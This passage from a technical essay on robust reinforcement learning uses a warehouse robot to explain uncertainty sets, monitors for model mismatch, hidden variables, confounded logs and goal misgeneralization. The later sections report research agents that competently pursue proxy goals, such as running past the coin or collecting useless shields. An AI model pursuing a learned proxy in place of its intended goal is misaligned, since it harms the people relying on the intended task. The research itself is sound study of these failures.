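taking the worst environment consistent with M. This benchmark is the best guaranteed reward under the hypothesis, whereas regret usually refers to the best reward possible in the real environment. If the regret grows more slowly than T for every hypothesis in a class, the agent's average reward eventually reaches the guarantee of the strongest true hypothesis. The agent need not be told which one that is.

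Their learning method works like a betting market. The market's odds are the current prediction, and each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the hypothesis is true and the odds lie far from its set. Another bettor profits when the odds predict too much reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays constant whatever happens. Since no bettor can win more than the total, the odds cannot stay wrong in either way for long. A second algorithm uses these predictions to choose actions that either earn high reward or help distinguish the hypotheses.

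For tasks that restart after H steps, with S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3. With ten steps, five states and two actions, the average regret per episode is about 158/√T if constants are left out too. The agent would need 2.5 million episodes to get it below 0.1, where the hypotheses promise at most 1 per episode.

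This greatly relaxes the need for a true model. In the restarting case, the class includes a hypothesis that allows any reward and any next state, so at least one hypothesis is always true, but that hypothesis guarantees nothing. The agent's guarantee is only as good as the most informative true hypothesis, and a shift can weaken that guarantee. If trips through the corridor succeed 85% of the time in summer and 70% in winter, only the 70% hypothesis is true all year.

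The result still requires the designer to know the reward function and the space of possible observations, so a forklift collision has to fit somewhere in that space, perhaps under "anything else". The task must also restart, which is impossible if the robot is wrecked. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows as √T. An agent can also have low average regret and still cause disasters early on, so the result is much better suited to a robot whose mistakes waste time than to one whose mistakes injure people.

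### Detecting that the set is wrong

A company may prefer to keep its certified policy and watch for evidence that the certificate no longer applies. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) also use bets to do this in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*. A monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step, it assigns a payoff to every possible next state so that the expected payoff is at most 1 under every kernel in the uncertainty set. It then multiplies its wealth by the payoff of the state that occurs. If the real kernel is in the set, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the robot runs. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

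Suppose the set allows a fall on up to 7% of ledge crossings and the real figure is 15%. The fastest-growing bet multiplies wealth by 0.15/0.07, or about 2.14, after a fall and by 0.85/0.93, or about 0.91, after a safe crossing. Log wealth then grows by an average of 0.038 per crossing, so the alarm comes after about 79 crossings and a dozen falls. A real monitor needs longer because it has to learn which bets to place.

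The monitor learns much faster when it can pool evidence across cells. In one of the paper's examples, a robot moves along a line of 13 cells while an unmodelled wind pushes it to the right. A monitor given the wind model in advance takes about 130 steps to raise the alarm. One that learns every transition separately takes 2,100 steps, and one that uses the robot's coordinates takes 350, because it can learn that the wind is the same everywhere.

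*Alignment Monitoring* (2025) introduced monitors that give each step a single score for how well the model predicted it. Here, they take about 1,200 steps to detect the wind if the robot usually drives left. If it drives left and right equally often, the errors cancel out and the monitors never detect the wind.

Kurečka and colleagues also ran 925 test cases, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps in each. Of the runs where a monitor with full knowledge detected a mismatch, their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0%, the score-based one 15.8%, and the one that learns each transition separately 21.5%. False alarms stayed below the 5% limit in every case where the model was correct.

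The monitor raises an alarm as soon as it observes an outcome that every kernel in the set rules out. In the corridor, this happens the first time a forklift hits the robot, after ten trips on average. The alarm could save the rest of a fleet, but not the first robot. The monitor also tests only the transitions that the robot experiences, so a robot that always uses the corridor provides no evidence about the ledge.

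### Adapting after an alarm

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) divides the response to an alarm into three stages. The agent locates the change, collects new data before it knows its next task, and then decides separately for each task whether it is ready. After an alarm about one corridor, the robot could then continue deliveries that avoid it.

Decisions to approve a policy can go wrong if they depend on outdated assumptions. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) presents a method that approves policies for industrial processes and can abstain when unsure. Its wrong-approval rate was 4.8% at a setting where it gave a verdict in 85% of cases. When conditions departed by 30% from the assumptions behind its certificates, the rate rose to 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%, still almost twice the original rate. The paper describes the guarantees as relative to the simulator and recommends a period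 of shadow operation, in which the policy runs without controlling anything.

Shrinking the uncertainty set as data arrive can also remove the planner's safety margin when the real environment lies outside the set. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) starts from a list of possible threats at each location. Sensor readings rule some of them out, and the planner becomes less cautious as the list gets shorter. Its guarantee covers only the threats still on the list. If a similar planner for the ledge considers fall probabilities of 2% and 7% when the real figure is 15%, the data will soon favour 7%. The planner will treat this as exact, with no margin left, although it is less than half the real risk. A monitor that keeps testing the remaining set could catch this error.

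Control engineers can also push the real system back towards the model. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) adds a feedback controller that counteracts unmodelled forces while the system runs. The controller's design guarantees that the real distribution of states stays within a known Wasserstein distance of the nominal one. The uncertainty set here consists of the state distributions within that distance, instead of transition kernels. Earlier controllers of the same family have flown on a Learjet and on a small-scale NASA test aircraft. The approach suits disturbances that a machine's own motors can oppose, such as a side wind or a tilted floor, but it does not protect against a collision with a forklift, which steering cannot undo.

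## When the state description leaves something out

Robust value iteration relies on the Markov assumption that the current state and action fix the distribution of the next state. This assumption can easily fail in a warehouse. Suppose the ledge is sometimes wet, with a 6% chance of a fall per crossing, and sometimes dry, with a 1% chance, and the state does not record which. The two conditions are equally likely at first, and each lasts for weeks. The chance of a fall then depends on earlier crossings, even when the recorded state is the same. It is 3.5% on the first crossing. If the robot falls, the ledge is probably wet, and the chance on the next crossing rises to 5.3%. After a hundred safe crossings, it drops to about 1%.

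This looks like a serious objection to robust planning, but some hidden variables leave the certificate intact.

### Hidden variables that stay within the set

So far, Nature has picked one kernel and kept it. Suppose Nature can instead pick new probabilities at every step, after seeing the entire history, as long as they come from the set 𝒫ₛₐ for the current state and action. Grand-Clément proves that under state-action rectangularity, this extra freedom does not help Nature against a policy that depends only on the current state.

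The proof is short. If the policy takes action a in state s, its robust values satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} p(s')\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v^{\pi}(s')\bigr] \ \ge\ v^{\pi}(s) \qquad \text{for every } p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}.$$

The expected first reward plus γ times the value of the next state is therefore at least v^π(s₀), whichever probabilities Nature picked. Applying the inequality again at the next state shows that the first two expected rewards, with the second discounted by γ, plus γ² times the expected value of the state after them are also at least v^π(s₀). Repeating this makes the leftover term vanish, so the whole expected return is at least v^π(s₀), even if Nature picks different probabilities each time.

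A hidden variable u, such as wetness, acts like one of these changing Natures. Given the visible history h, the probability of the next state is

$$\Pr(s' \mid h, a) = \sum_{u} \Pr(u \mid h)\, P(s' \mid s, a, u).$$

On the ledge, the chance of a fall is a weighted average of 6% and 1%, so it always lies between them. The set with radius 0.05 allows anything up to 7%. A robot that takes the ledge therefore earns at least the certified 2.3 on average. It actually earns 3.4 when the floor is wet and 8.9 when it is dry. The designer does not need to know how often the floor is wet, or even that wetness matters. The guarantee also holds if the hidden variable responds to the robot's own driving, as tyre wear does. The same argument applies to costs, so a limit on the expected number of accidents also holds.

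The weighted average belongs to the set if the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Under state-action rectangularity, the bound holds even without convexity, because a mixture is never worse than its worst component. Convexity matters more for sets that are only state-rectangular. Grand-Clément shows that without convexity, the best policy against a changing kernel can differ from the best policy against a fixed one.

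This protection can sacrifice value when the hidden variable is fixed. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) collects Iyengar's results on fixed and changing kernels. The value against a changing kernel is a lower bound on the value against a fixed one, but the best policy against a fixed kernel may need memory, as it did at the two doors, and computing it is NP-hard. In the example, the robust planner sends the robot down the corridor, worth 5.94 in the nominal model, even in weeks when the ledge is dry and worth 8.9.

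The argument also fails for sets that link states. One of Grand-Clément's examples can be read as a robot that stands in one of two loading bays on a tilting floor. A left tilt rolls it into the left bay and a right tilt into the right bay, from either bay. It earns 1 for each step that ends in the bay where it began. The set contains every kernel that tilts the floor left with some fixed probability at each step, including 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the worst of these kernels still gives a return of about 50. But if the tilt switches sides at every step, the robot always changes bays and earns nothing. With a rectangular set, the worst-case return would already have been 0. Rectangularity overstated the danger of the tilted floor with two ledges, but it also protects against a tilt that changes.

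### Merged states

A hidden variable can also push the transition probabilities outside the set, and the designer may create one by describing the state too coarsely. Suppose the state "on the ledge" covers both a robot close to the edge, with a 21% chance of falling, and a robot close to the wall, with a 1% chance. During training the robot is close to the edge on 5% of crossings, so it falls on 2% of them. A new policy then saves time by driving close to the edge on half its crossings. Although the floor hasn't changed, the robot now falls on 11% of crossings, which is outside the set, and its return is −2.1.

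*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which merging two states makes both transitions and rewards depend on history. The same merger can produce many different MDPs, depending on the weight given to each original state. In a nominal model estimated from data, these weights come from the policy that collected the data.

Robust planning can still work with merged states if the sets are large enough. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, state two conditions for this. No merged state may combine safe and unsafe situations, and its set must contain the transition probabilities of every situation it covers. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, are stricter and require merged states to have the same safety label, available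 actions and transition sets. Their shield is a program that restricts the agent's choices to keep the worst-case probability of a violation within a budget. Under this rule, the shield can ignore details irrelevant to safety, such as what is in the bins. The guarantee holds even against a Nature that uses the whole history.

The condition about unsafe situations is separate because changing the transition probabilities cannot correct a wrong label. Suppose the state "fallen" applies whether a robot lands on an empty floor or on a person, and the reward is −100 either way. A different transition kernel can make falls more frequent, but it cannot change the reward for a fall. The certificate can therefore be correct about the return without giving any information about injuries.

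Meeting the condition on transitions can make the plan more conservative. The set for the ledge must now allow a 21% chance of a fall, which lowers the ledge's worst-case value to −13.1, so the planner avoids it. Splitting the ledge into an edge state and a wall state would help, but Gracia and Lahijanian point out that finer divisions do not always tighten the bounds and can make them worse.

One cause is the way designers record the uncertainty. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that a gust from the right blows the robot to the left, into cell A or B depending on its exact position. There is also a 0.1 probability that a gust from the left blows it to the right, into C or D. An interval set records only that each cell has a probability between 0 and 0.1, and that the four add up to 0.2. It therefore allows A and B to have 0.1 each, which gives the robot a 20% chance of ending up on the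 left when the real chance is 10%. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) calls such extra distributions spurious. A set-valued model avoids this one by recording that 0.1 of the probability goes to A or B and 0.1 to C or D.

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the bounds from set-valued models converge to the true probability as the regions shrink, and that interval models lack this guarantee. They assume the designer knows the underlying dynamics exactly, so their sets cover the error from merging states but don't allow for distribution shift.

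Merging can be harmless under weaker conditions. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) shows that an agent can plan as if the merged states formed an MDP, even when they don't, provided the merged situations have the same values and policy. But for a robust planner, the values and policy would have to match under every relevant transition kernel. Two positions on the ledge may be equally good when the floor is dry and very different when it is wet, so merging them can work in training and fail after the shift.

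### Wrong readings, late commands and missing outcomes

A faulty sensor makes the policy choose its action for one state while the robot is in another. Suppose dust on the scanner makes some ledges look like corridors, so that 5% of the apparent corridors the robot enters are really ledges. At corridor speed, the robot falls off 40% of these ledges and otherwise arrives and receives the usual 6. Its average return from entering an apparent corridor is then 0.95 × 5.94 + 0.05 × (0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 100), or about 3.82, which is below the certified 5.64.

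The designer could treat the scanner reading as the state. The uncertainty set for a corridor reading must then include the transitions from every place that can produce that reading, by the rule for merged states. That set allows a 40% chance of a fall every time, as if the scanner were always wrong, and gives the corridor a worst-case value of −36.4. A less pessimistic plan has to account for how often the scanner is wrong.

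Delays cause a similar mismatch. If the brakes engage one step late, a robot that commands a stop at the edge of a loading dock rolls forward on its previous command. An uncertainty set that allows at most 0.05 of the probability to shift away from "stays put" excludes this, because the robot rolls forward every time. Adding pending commands to the state restores the Markov assumption but makes the state space grow quickly. With four possible commands and a delay of five steps, 1,000 states become 1,024,000. If the delay varies, the state must hold enough commands for the longest delay.

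The model may have no state for some harms. Suppose its only outcomes are "arrived", "late" and "fallen", and the robot knocks someone over and then stops, so the log records a late delivery. The corridor's uncertainty set allows late deliveries on up to 6% of trips, so a monitor that checks recorded outcomes would raise no alarm while these accidents and ordinary delays together stay below that rate. The harm itself has to be recorded, which requires a sensor or a person to detect it.

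### Planning with a memory

For other hidden variables, the robot can use its history, most simply by adding the last few readings and actions to the state. Each combination then needs its own transition estimates, so there are fewer samples for each estimate. If the data split evenly over 100 histories, each has a hundredth of the samples, and the L1 radius becomes at least ten times as large.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) represents history more compactly. The agent receives observations instead of the state and keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. On the wet or dry ledge, the belief is one number, the probability that the floor is wet. A crossing is worth more than the corridor's nominal 5.94 as long as this probability is below about 54%. The robot starts at 50%, so it takes the ledge. After a fall, its belief rises to 86% and it switches to the corridor.

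A robust POMDP adds an uncertainty set, so the robot can no longer rely on a single belief. The same history supports different beliefs depending on which probabilities Nature used. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the robust value now depends on whether Nature is fixed or changing, unlike in a fully observed rectangular problem. In a small example, the best guaranteed return is 66⅔ if Nature must commit at the start and 65½ if it can choose again at each step. Nature gains by reacting to the history because the agent's choices also depend on what it has seen.

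Designers therefore have to decide which kind of uncertainty they face. Bovy and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that drifts by an unknown but constant amount if a blade is dented, and by a changing amount in wind. Nature can keep its choice fixed even when it is allowed to change it, so a bound computed for wind also holds for the dented blade, though it may be too cautious. In another example, one unknown number affects both actions, and the value is 150 if Nature chooses before the agent acts and 30 if it chooses afterwards. The paper also shows how to rewrite a model with uncertain observations as one with exact observations, so dust on the scanner can be treated as uncertainty about transitions after all.

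The main obstacle is computation. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) compares planning with and without full observation, for rectangular uncertainty sets defined by linear inequalities. When the agent sees the state, an algorithm can decide in linear time whether the agent can avoid a bad state with certainty. When the state is hidden, this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Safety requirements usually set a probability, such as at least a 95% chance of never falling. With a hidden state, whether an agent can meet such a requirement is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every model.

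Robustness causes only part of the difficulty, since Suilen and colleagues note that finding optimal policies over an infinite horizon is already undecidable for ordinary POMDPs. They also describe an easier special case, in which the real environment is one of a few known ones and never changes. With two environments, such as a permanently wet and a permanently dry floor, deciding whether the robot can reach its goal with probability one takes polynomial time.

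Checking a finished controller is easier than finding the best one. If the controller has a finite memory, engineers can treat the true state and the memory's contents as one larger state. With the controller's choices fixed, a form of robust value iteration can then compute its worst-case value over a rectangular uncertainty set. The calculation may give Nature more information than it would really have, so the result is a valid lower bound. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) also starts from a finished policy and searches for the largest observation error the policy can tolerate before its value drops by more than a chosen amount.

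### Data from drivers who saw more

A hidden variable can also distort the data the designer uses to build the uncertainty set. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) defines an unmeasured confounder as a variable that affects both the recorded action and the resulting reward but is missing from the data.

Suppose human drivers used the ledge before the robot arrived. The floor was wet on half of all trips, independently each time. The drivers could see this and took the ledge on 90% of dry trips and 10% of wet ones, so only a tenth of the crossings in the log were wet. The recorded fall rate is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.5%. A robot that always takes the ledge will fall on 3.5% of crossings, because half of them will be wet. As with simulator data, a larger log only narrows the uncertainty set around the wrong rate of 1.5%.

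Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, turn this problem into a robust MDP. They assume that knowing the hidden variable's value would multiply or divide the odds of the drivers taking any action by at most Λ. If the drivers took action a in state s with overall probability b, the true probability of each next state is between b + (1 − b)/Λ and b + Λ(1 − b) times the recorded one. In the example, b is 0.5, which gives these limits for the ledge.

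| Assumed Λ | Highest chance of a fall in the set | Worst-case value of the ledge | Contains the true 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 1.5% | 8.35 | No |
| 3 | 3.0% | 6.70 | No |
| 9 | 7.5% | 1.75 | Yes |

The drivers' odds of taking the ledge were 9 to 1 on dry trips and even overall, so the correct Λ is 9, but no one could work this out from the log. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe a common way of choosing Λ, which compares the hidden variable with a recorded one. In a medical study where smoking has a Λ of 1.5, for example, a researcher might argue that no hidden variable has twice smoking's explanatory power and choose 3. Choosing 3 for the ledge would be unsafe. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) shows that value estimates can be arbitrarily bad without a limit such as Λ.

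The method also assumes that the confounder's value at each step does not depend on earlier states, actions or confounder values. Under this assumption the recorded states are Markov, which engineers can test. A floor that stays wet for weeks would fail the test, because falls would come in clusters. With more than two actions, the bounds remain valid but may be looser than necessary. Like a Kullback–Leibler set, this set excludes any outcome that never appears in the log. If the drivers never took the ledge in wet conditions, no finite Λ is large enough to cover that case.

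Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing Λ. Their bound uses the logged outcomes in cases where the demonstrator took the action being evaluated, and assumes the worst reward and next state in all other cases. In the ledge example, the bound is 0.5 × 8.35 − 0.5 × 100, or about −45.8, while the true value is 6.15. The bound is valid but far too low to justify approving anything.

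Robust planning can still help in training. In a version of the video game Pong, Li and colleagues hid the opponent from the learner but not from the demonstrator. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the recordings than they were. Standard deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action, failed to learn an effective policy from these recordings. The version with the pessimistic bound consistently outperformed it across twelve confounded Atari games. However, the pessimistic version searches for the worst next state only by random sampling, so the finished policy has no certificate.

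## When the agent has learned the wrong goal

A robot with a dusty scanner still heads for the packing station. The robot that carries its bins past a relocated station to the end of the aisle has a working scanner and drives well, but it goes to the wrong place. Whether this second failure can happen depends on how the robot got its policy.

Robust value iteration takes the reward function as an input and applies it at every state in the table. If the table includes states in which the station is halfway down the aisle, the planner calculates that a delivery there earns 10, even if the station has never been there. If the state description is adequate, such a planner pursues a wrong goal only if the designer gave it a wrong reward.

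A neural network never receives the reward function, which is used only during training to adjust the network's weights. At deployment, the network turns camera images into motor commands by following whatever rule earned enough reward in the training layouts. A proxy is a goal, such as reaching the end of the aisle, that earned about as much reward in those layouts as the intended goal.

Some agents, such as PlaNet (which Ngo and colleagues discuss), plan with a reward model learned from data. If that model gives high reward for reaching the end of the aisle, making the planner robust to uncertainty about transitions does not correct the error.

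### Experiments in games and mazes

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random instead, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

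In another of their experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Training did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice depended on the biases of the network and the learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring reward more often.

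An agent that misses the coin may also be incompetent. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if it would do the task well after a little extra training. By this test, a warehouse robot that learns to use the relocated station after a few practice runs was already capable of using it before those runs.

They also show that skill can make the result worse. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected one penalty after another. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Following the wrong partner did more damage than getting stuck, because doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

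An agent can pursue the wrong goal even when the transition kernel does not change, as in another of their games. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, which were now useless, and so collected fewer apples. The rules were the same throughout, so even an uncertainty set of radius zero would have contained the test environment. An exact planner would have computed the right action for a world without monsters, but the network had hardly ever seen such a world in training. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps switched to apples as intended.

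### What an uncertainty set can expose

A robust MDP models uncertainty about transitions, but it can also help when an agent has learned the wrong goal, because a designer can write a change of layout as a change of transitions. Unloading at the end of the aisle leads to the state "delivered" when the station is there and to "misplaced" when the station is in the middle. The reward is 10 for "delivered" and 0 for "misplaced" in both layouts. If the uncertainty set contains both transition kernels, a robot that always unloads at the end earns 10 under one and 0 under the other, so training can penalize it.

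Suppose the uncertainty set contains a hundred levels of floor friction but only one layout, with the station at the end. Going to the station and going to the end are then the same behaviour and earn the same return at every friction level. Any score computed from those returns, whether an average, a minimum or a regret, is also the same for both goals, and widening the range of friction cannot change this.

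In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about how an agent can learn the wrong goal. They call training ambiguous between two goals if both goals make the same policies optimal in every training condition. If training is ambiguous in this way, the goals diverge sharply in other conditions, and the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may return one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.

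The result shows what is possible but not how likely it is. A network's biases could favour the intended goal, but the designer would need evidence for that beyond good behaviour in training. The more dependable remedy is to add training environments in which the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour, provided the designer can produce such environments and reward the right behaviour in them.

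### Average return, worst-case return and regret

Even when the uncertainty set contains the right environments, the training objective determines how much weight they get. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare three objectives. They call each possible environment a level, with its own starting state and transitions. A level distinguishes the proxy goal from the true goal if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal. The fraction of levels that distinguish the two goals is α in training and a larger β in deployment.

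Domain randomization maximizes average return, but in practice training only gets within some margin ε of the best average. Assume returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and β of deployment levels. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average training loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at this policy. At deployment its average loss is at least βC, where C is the least it loses in any distinguishing level. For example, if α and ε are both 1%, β is 100% and C is 0.9, a policy within 0.01 of the best training score can lose 0.9 or more after the shift.

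The second objective is minimax regret. Write V(π; θ) for the return of policy π in level θ. Its regret there is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Regret compares a policy with the best one possible in the level, whereas the earlier comparison used a company's existing policy as the standard. The minimax regret policy is the one whose largest regret over all levels is smallest.

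If the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that such a policy stays within ε of the best return under every shift among those levels. The guarantee holds whatever the share of distinguishing levels in training, because the objective depends on the worst level, however rare it is.

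The third objective, maximin value, is used in robust MDPs and is vulnerable. Consider a mouse that earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in either of two mazes. In the first maze, walls enclose the cheese, so no policy can reach it. In the second, the cheese is reachable but away from the corner where it usually lay in training.

| Policy | Return in the walled-off maze | Return in the open maze | Lowest return | Highest regret |
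|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both policies have a lowest return of 0, and no policy can do better, so both are optimal under maximin. Minimax regret selects the cheese policy. No policy can get more than 0 in the walled-off maze, so neither policy has any regret there, but the corner policy has a regret of 1 in the open maze.

The theorem on maximin generalizes this example. A policy can be maximin-optimal even if it earns no more than about the best return possible in the hardest level when it is in levels that allow far higher returns. One level where no policy can do well is therefore enough to remove any incentive to pursue the true goal in the others.

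Only some forms of robust planning have this weakness. If the layout is part of the state, robust value iteration maximizes the worst-case return separately for each state, so it sends the mouse to the cheese in the open maze whatever happens in the walled-off one. The problem arises when a policy is scored only by its lowest return on any level, or when training concentrates on the levels with the lowest returns.

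Minimizing the maximum regret also has a drawback when the agent cannot tell which environment it is in. In the first warehouse example, the robot could take a corner fast or slowly, and its chance of slipping at full speed was between 1% and 10%. Driving slowly has a regret of 3.01 if the slip probability is 1%, and driving fast has a regret of 5.94 if it is 10%. The policy with the smallest maximum regret drives fast about 34% of the time, which still leaves a regret of about 2.00 at both extremes.

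On the slickest floor, that policy earns 2.94 and crashes on 4% of trips, while always driving slowly earns 4.94 and crashes on 1%. Some regret of this kind is unavoidable when the level is hidden, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound is weaker for hidden levels than for visible ones. A designer can also minimize maximum regret subject to a safety constraint. If the worst-case chance of a crash must stay below 2%, the robot may drive fast on at most 11% of trips, and its maximum regret rises to 2.67.

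### Testing the three objectives

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on levels generated to separate the two goals.

| Maze | True goal | Proxy | Share at which domain randomization avoided the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
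| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The agents that failed were still competent. They performed well in ordinary levels, and in the test levels they went to the corner or the dish, or gathered more keys than they could use.

The regret-based methods keep a buffer of 4,096 levels and proceed in a loop:

1. Generate new levels from the training distribution.
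2. Estimate the current policy's regret in each one.
3. Keep the levels with the highest regret in the buffer.
4. Train the policy on levels from the buffer.

Prioritized level replay does only this. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it trains on, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the edited levels that have high regret. This can turn one useful level into many similar ones.

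In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels distinguished it from the proxy goal, and some did so at lower shares. They worked by showing the agent far more of these levels than random sampling would. In Cheese on a Dish, longer training improved domain randomization somewhat, but when these levels were rarest, 1.5 billion steps still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

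The weak point was the estimate of regret. Nobody knows the best possible return in a complicated level, so the practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. In Keys and Chests, the agent rarely got a high return in the levels that mattered, so their estimated regret was small and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. When the researchers used a graph algorithm to compute the true best return, ACCEL worked in all three mazes at every share above zero. No such algorithm exists for a warehouse, so the practical version is a better guide to what a company could expect today.

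When the original distribution contained no levels that distinguished the goals, the standard methods failed because their buffers had none to keep. ACCEL still succeeded if its edits could move the cheese. This supports the argument about uncertainty sets. Success depends on whether the training process can reach an environment that separates the goals, even if the original distribution never produces one.

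The training environments do not have to match deployment exactly. In another experiment, the cheese in the distinguishing levels stayed within a small region around the corner, while in the test levels it could be anywhere. Some regret-based agents still learned to seek the cheese, but domain randomization did badly for every size of region. Even otherwise successful agents sometimes failed at individual cheese positions. The theorem rules out such failures only for a policy that has nearly minimized its maximum regret, and current training methods don't always find one.

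Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested maximin versions of the same methods, which kept the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. These versions performed worst. For most training distributions, about 80% of the levels in the Cheese in the Corner buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels that the generator produced. The agents got almost no reward to learn from and performed poorly even in ordinary levels.

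Filtering out the unsolvable levels would help with learning, but if the best possible return on one remaining level were 0.1, the classical robust objective would still not reward the agent for scoring above 0.1 on the others. The evidence therefore favours regret over the classical robust objective for training a network over varied layouts, although it comes from small mazes.

### A proof that covers every state

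Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have a more ambitious answer, which is to prove mathematically that an AI system's behaviour has a desired property in every possible state. They argue that misgeneralization can occur whenever a property has been tested in only some of the possible states, and such a proof leaves no untested state in which the property could fail. These proofs are possible in principle even for neural networks, and where certainty is out of reach, a proof may still bound the probability of failure.

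The argument is sound, and it works without knowing what goal the network has learned. Suppose the warehouse's operators require a proof that the robot delivers at least 95% of its bins to the station in every layout in the model. A robot that always drives to the end of the aisle fails this requirement if the model includes even one layout with the station in the middle.

The choice of which property to prove matters as much as the coverage of states. A proof that the robot never hits anyone would hold for the end-of-aisle robot, which carries its bins to the wrong place without hitting anyone. For a proof to rule out a wrong goal, the designer has to state the intended goal in the property, and the model has to include the layouts in which the proxy and the goal differ.

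Critics also doubt that anyone can check every state of a realistic model. The usual reply is to merge states, which can keep the bounds valid but makes them looser. If they are too loose to be useful, the company rejects the robot, which is a much less harmful mistake than deploying a bad one. I find this reply convincing as a defence of the method's safety, but it leaves open whether any useful robot would pass.

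Ngo and colleagues' warning about better transition models applies when there is no such proof. Suppose the end of the aisle has become a fire exit, and a robot trained in the ordinary way skids and gives up on 30% of trips when the floor is wet, so it leaves 70 bins in front of the exit for every 100 trips. Robust training that cuts the failures to 2% makes the robot safer by the usual measures of driving skill, but it also raises the number of bins blocking the exit to 98.

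The two positions are compatible because they concern different rewards. A higher worst-case score means a better guarantee on what engineers care about if they measure the policy against the correct reward in every relevant state. But if the planner uses a reward model that the agent learned, the score measures success at whatever that model rewards. Anyone who reports a robustness gain should therefore say which reward they used.

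### Predicting the learned goal

Designers could choose training environments more easily if they could predict which proxy an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents had one goal, and others had two in succession. Brown and Young then offered each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs.

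The agents behaved much more consistently than their training required. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, and these scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour did, but colour had mattered more in Langosco and colleagues' maze. A designer therefore cannot assume that the same feature will dominate in every network and task.

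Goals from early training also persisted after the agent had learned a new goal. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the weights on its features. Training raises the weights on the current goal's features until the goal reaches a target value.

If the target value is 1 and the network learns all features equally fast, training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 0.5 each. If the second goal is a black cross, its shape already gives it a value of 0.5, so training adds only 0.25 to "black" and 0.25 to "cross". A black cross is now worth 1, but a red cross is worth 0.5 + 0.75, or 1.25. The model predicts that the agent will prefer the old goal if it meets both, even though it now performs well on the new one.

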